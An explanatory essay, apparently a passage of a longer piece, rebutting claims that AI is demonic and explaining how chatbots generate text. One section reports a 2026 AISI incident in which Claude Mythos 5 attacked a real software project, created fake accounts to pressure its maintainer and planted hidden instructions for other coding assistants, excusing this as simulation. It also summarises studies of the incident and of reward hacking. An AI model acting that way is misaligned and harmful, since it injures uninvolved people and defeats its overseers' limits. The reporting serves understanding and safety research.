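The resemblance is striking, but most people on that forum were not worshipping anything. Epstein admits that many who imagine such things may be joking. He offers Lincoln Cannon as a counterexample, a Mormon transhumanist who said of the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing." Cannon is sincere, but he was already religious, so his example doesn't help much in understanding the atheists.

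### One engineer and a secret elite

Way of the Future supports part of what Jones says. Levandowski, a rich engineer at one of the world's most powerful companies, stated in official papers that he wanted to help build a god and have people worship it, and he told a magazine that he expected it to take charge of the planet. Jones did not simply invent the idea of "AI gods", and people can reasonably dislike Levandowski's plan without believing in any conspiracy.

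Levandowski is much harder to connect to the globalists. Uber fired him, and Google won a $179 million judgment that pushed him into bankruptcy, so any elite backing him did little to protect him. One Uber executive told Forbes he hadn't known that he had a role in the church. Although Levandowski kept quiet about the church for two years, he had registered it with the state, where a reporter could find it, and once it was public he urged believers to tell their friends. He also wanted the machine to look after people, whereas Jones says the globalists want to kill most of them.

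Levandowski's pardon is the best evidence that he had powerful friends. According to Epstein, Peter Thiel was among those who encouraged Trump to grant it. But this argument would be awkward for Jones to make, because he treated Trump's election as a victory over the globalists and defended Thiel to Carlson.

The large AI companies would give Jones a stronger case than Way of the Future, which had no building. They have far more money than Levandowski ever had, and several of their founders openly want to build superintelligence, which Shullenberger (2026) calls "quasi-divine" in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*. But he also compares the rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceXAI to the feuds of splinter sects, and companies competing to build superintelligence first are unlikely to be carrying out a single plan.

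## Does the evidence support a demonic reading of AI?

Jones has never set out his case against AI as a formal argument, but it seems to have three steps:

1. Some of the people building AI say they are making a god.
2. They want power over the rest of humanity.
3. A non-human evil directs them, or speaks through their machines.

The first step is true, and a weaker version of the second is true of some people. There is no good evidence for the third, and the first two do very little to support it.

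### From making a god to serving a demon

Anthony Levandowski's example is enough to establish the first step, but there are others. In early 2025 Bryan Johnson, an American entrepreneur known for a health regime meant to prolong his life, told the journalist Bari Weiss that "we are creating God" in the form of superintelligence. BreakPoint's *Is Artificial Intelligence Connecting Humans to Demons?* quotes him as saying that people had the old story backwards, and would create God in their own image. Johnson is not known for building AI, so his remark is better evidence of the mood in technology circles than of anyone's plans.

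The English philosopher Nick Land goes much further, at least according to Conrad Flynn, a writer and producer who says he is no scholar. Flynn's interview with Tucker Carlson premiered on 3 October 2025, shortly before Jones's. In The Singju Post's transcript, Flynn gives Land's position as "We are building the demons from the Book of Revelation with AI", and Carlson adds that Land is in favor of it.

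Flynn then claimed that "a lot of these guys" think the same, citing Elon Musk's line about summoning the demon. Carlson pointed out that Musk had meant it as a warning, which left Flynn little evidence that Land's view is common. People had told Flynn that Land was very influential in Silicon Valley, but engineers can read Land's work without sharing his religious beliefs.

The second step confuses wanting a machine to control the planet, as Levandowski did, with wanting to control it oneself. AI companies do want money and influence, but that does not mean they want to rule mankind. Flynn described investors who fear that AI will end the world and still cannot stop "cutting checks". Carlson, who said he knew many such people, said they keep investing because the American economy is heavily invested in AI and because they fear that China will get there first. Greed and rivalry explain the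 investors' behaviour without a secret plan or demonic influence.

The third step of the argument goes from what people say about their machines to what the machines are. One of Flynn's own examples shows why that doesn't work. Jack Parsons, a pioneer of American rocketry, performed rituals in Pasadena to bring a supernatural being into the world. His rockets flew because they burned fuel and pushed out hot gas, and engineers with no interest in magic could build them just as well. A chatbot built by occultists would likewise work by ordinary physical means.

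Flynn also said that people who take the drug ketamine keep getting the same idea, that machines are evolving to take over. He traced the idea to the scientist John C. Lilly in the 1970s. Carlson thought that shared visions must come from outside the people who have them. But human brains are alike, and a drug affects them in similar ways. People in technology have also grown up with the same films, including the *Terminator* series that Flynn mentioned. Jones's story about the creatures people meet on DMT has the same weakness. Two strangers separately returning from their visions with the same long number would be much more convincing, but neither Flynn nor Jones offered anything like that.

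### How a chatbot produces text

The other version of the third step is the conduit claim, and judging it requires some idea of how a large language model works.

Developers collect a vast amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers. In training, it takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the numbers to make that token slightly more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts text very well, which requires it to learn a great deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. Developers then train it further by rewarding it for giving answers people like and for completing tasks.

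When someone types a question, the same calculation gives probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the next one. Nobody chooses the words in advance, and even the developers often cannot explain why a model gave one answer rather than another. That probably makes chatbots feel uncanny, but being unable to explain an answer is not evidence that a spirit produced it.

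Sinister replies from chatbots have more ordinary causes than demons. The training text includes horror stories, scripture, and decades of science fiction about evil machines. A user's prompt steers the model towards some of this material, so a person who asks in an ominous tone whether a demon is present may well be told yes in the same tone. A chatbot given a character to play will also tend to invent a story for it. People then share the rare creepy reply and forget the many ordinary ones.

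Michael Knowles, a Catholic host at the conservative Daily Wire, made one of the clearest claims that AI can be a conduit for demons in March 2023. We Hunted the Mammoth, a blog hostile to him, quotes him at length. Knowles had read a CNN story about a woman who created an AI boyfriend. Within eleven messages, it told her that it had been cheating on her. She thought it had picked this up from the internet, but Knowles asked, "what if it is demons?" He said that AI was not itself the devil, only that "evil spirits can use these things". He was struck that the bot had gone for the woman's weak spot, since he thought she had a lot of hang-ups about relationships.

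The woman's own explanation is better. She had asked for a boyfriend, and cheating is one of the most common plots in stories about boyfriends. One of the blog's readers added that people tend not to write at length about healthy relationships. The bot also needed no special insight into her to hurt her, because that announcement would hurt almost anyone in a romance. Knowles also found it strange that the output was the opposite of her input. But her messages were only a small influence on the reply, and much of the remaining influence came from the training text.

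### What difference would a demon make?

If a demon changed a model's words as they appeared, engineers should in principle be able to detect it. They can rerun the conversation with the same model, prompt and random choices, and the reply should be the same, apart from tiny rounding differences that they can also control. An altered reply would not match the calculation. Different replies to the same prompt in ordinary use are not evidence of this, because companies deliberately build randomness into their chatbots.

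Another sign would be knowledge that the model could not have got from its training, its user or the internet. A chatbot that could reliably state the contents of sealed envelopes would be very hard to explain. Even then, showing that the source was a demon would take a further argument.

In the Roman Ritual of 1614, its traditional guide for exorcists, the Catholic Church told priests not to conclude too readily that someone was possessed. The signs of possession it listed included speaking an unknown language and revealing hidden things. The Church devised these signs for human beings, and it would be astonishing if a person suddenly spoke a language they had never learned. A chatbot can use dozens of languages only because it was trained on text in them.

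BreakPoint describes a more technical version of the conduit claim, taken from religious studies professor Diana Pasulka's book *Encounters*. Simone Plante, an AI and quantum computing expert who appears in the book, believes that non-material beings can interact with people at the quantum level, and that quantum computers let them communicate more freely. Today's chatbots run on ordinary digital chips, so her theory would not explain them even if it were correct.

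Nobody can refute a believer who says that demons are too clever to leave traces, or that they work through the people who wrote the training text. But if a model with a demon behind it looks exactly like a model without one, a creepy reply cannot be evidence for the demon.

### When a model really does attack someone

Many AI researchers share Jones's fear that people will lose control of AI, but they attribute the risk to the goals that AI systems end up with. Those goals can go wrong without malice from a person or a spirit. Sometimes developers specify a goal badly. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the program went round in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. A model can also learn from its training to pursue something its developers never intended.

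Secular warnings about AI can sound almost as apocalyptic as Jones's. Troy Farah complained in Salon in September 2026 that the heads of AI companies were "warning or threatening" the public that their products could wipe out humanity, and he suspected that a good deal of this was marketing. That is a fair reason to be wary of the companies, but the problem still deserves attention because researchers have now caught a model doing something seriously wrong and have been able to study why.

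In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing several models on a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards against hacking off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what was happening. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of those 10 runs, out of the 43 in which it was tested.

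In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. In its written reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted, but treats the case as an alignment failure, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended and respect its limits.

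Anyone inclined to see demons in AI could point to the false identities and the string of excuses in this case, among other things. But unlike an exorcist with a possessed person, the researchers could put the model back in the same situation and change the information it had.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on during its long task, as it stood just before the model submitted the code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer directly.

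After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. That is still too many, but a plain written instruction had stopped most of the attacks.

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of "motivated reasoning". It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use those files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue. They suspect training had favoured completing tasks too strongly, but admit their evidence for this is indirect because they don't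 know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

If training caused this behavior, models trained differently should behave differently, and they did. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Mythos 5.1, a later version, in 0.3%. Two other models never tried. The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret too, because its reasoning usually described the tools as fake.

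The training explanation may be wrong, but researchers can act on it by changing the training and checking whether the change worked. A demonic explanation would not help them predict which models will cause trouble or understand why a sentence in a summary makes such a difference. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, a sensible precaution whatever the cause.

### Idolatry without a demon in the machine

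Christians can drop the third step and still have a serious objection to AI. John Stonestreet, who wrote the BreakPoint commentary and runs the Colson Center, an American evangelical organisation, comes close to doing this. He attributed the conduit claim to "some" people, agreed that it sounded weird, and reminded readers that the Bible teaches that demons are real. But he based his conclusion on the first chapter of Paul's letter to the Romans, where people worship created things instead of their Creator. He thought that spiritual enemies would encourage this temptation. On that view, demons influence the people who worship AI, and the engineers can still be entirely right about what the computer is.

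By Christian standards, a man who expects AI to save him from death, or who obeys a chatbot against his conscience, has made it an idol, but someone who uses it to translate a letter has not. Other cases are harder, such as a lonely person who confides only in a chatbot. No experiment could settle them all, because the charge of idolatry is religious. But people who don't believe in God can accept part of it, since it is possible to trust AI far more than it deserves. Mythos 5's excuses for attacking a stranger are a good reason to be careful.

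The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck uses imagery much closer to Jones's. According to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI* (2026), he compared AI to the Tower of Babel and to the Watchers, angels in the ancient Jewish Book of Enoch who come down to earth and teach people forbidden skills. The Watchers closely resemble the creatures who explain AI to engineers in Jones's story. But Beck used them to warn about abilities "that we have not earned" and are not ready to carry, and people can take that warning seriously without believing that angels were involved.

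Gary DeMar, an American Christian writer who argues that most of the New Testament's end-times prophecies came true in the first century, has less patience with such fears. According to the description of The Gary DeMar Podcast's *The Organic Truth Behind Artificial Intelligence*, many Christians "irrationally fear AI" because they expect it to play a part in the end times, but "it all depends on the programming". That rightly puts the responsibility on people, but "programming" is slightly misleading, because developers shape a model through training and it can pick up habits that nobody wrote into it.

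Some churches have let AI lead worship. In June 2023, more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany, that the theologian Jonas Simmerlein had produced mostly with ChatGPT. Some attendees found it soulless, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that AI is a conduit for demonic forces.

When reporters asked Pope Leo XIV about AI on a flight from Metz to Rome in September 2026, he cautioned against dismissing warnings about what it could do to humanity but said he could still "sleep at night", according to The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026). The Catholic Church teaches that the devil is real, and its bishops still appoint exorcists, so disbelief in demons is unlikely to explain his calm.
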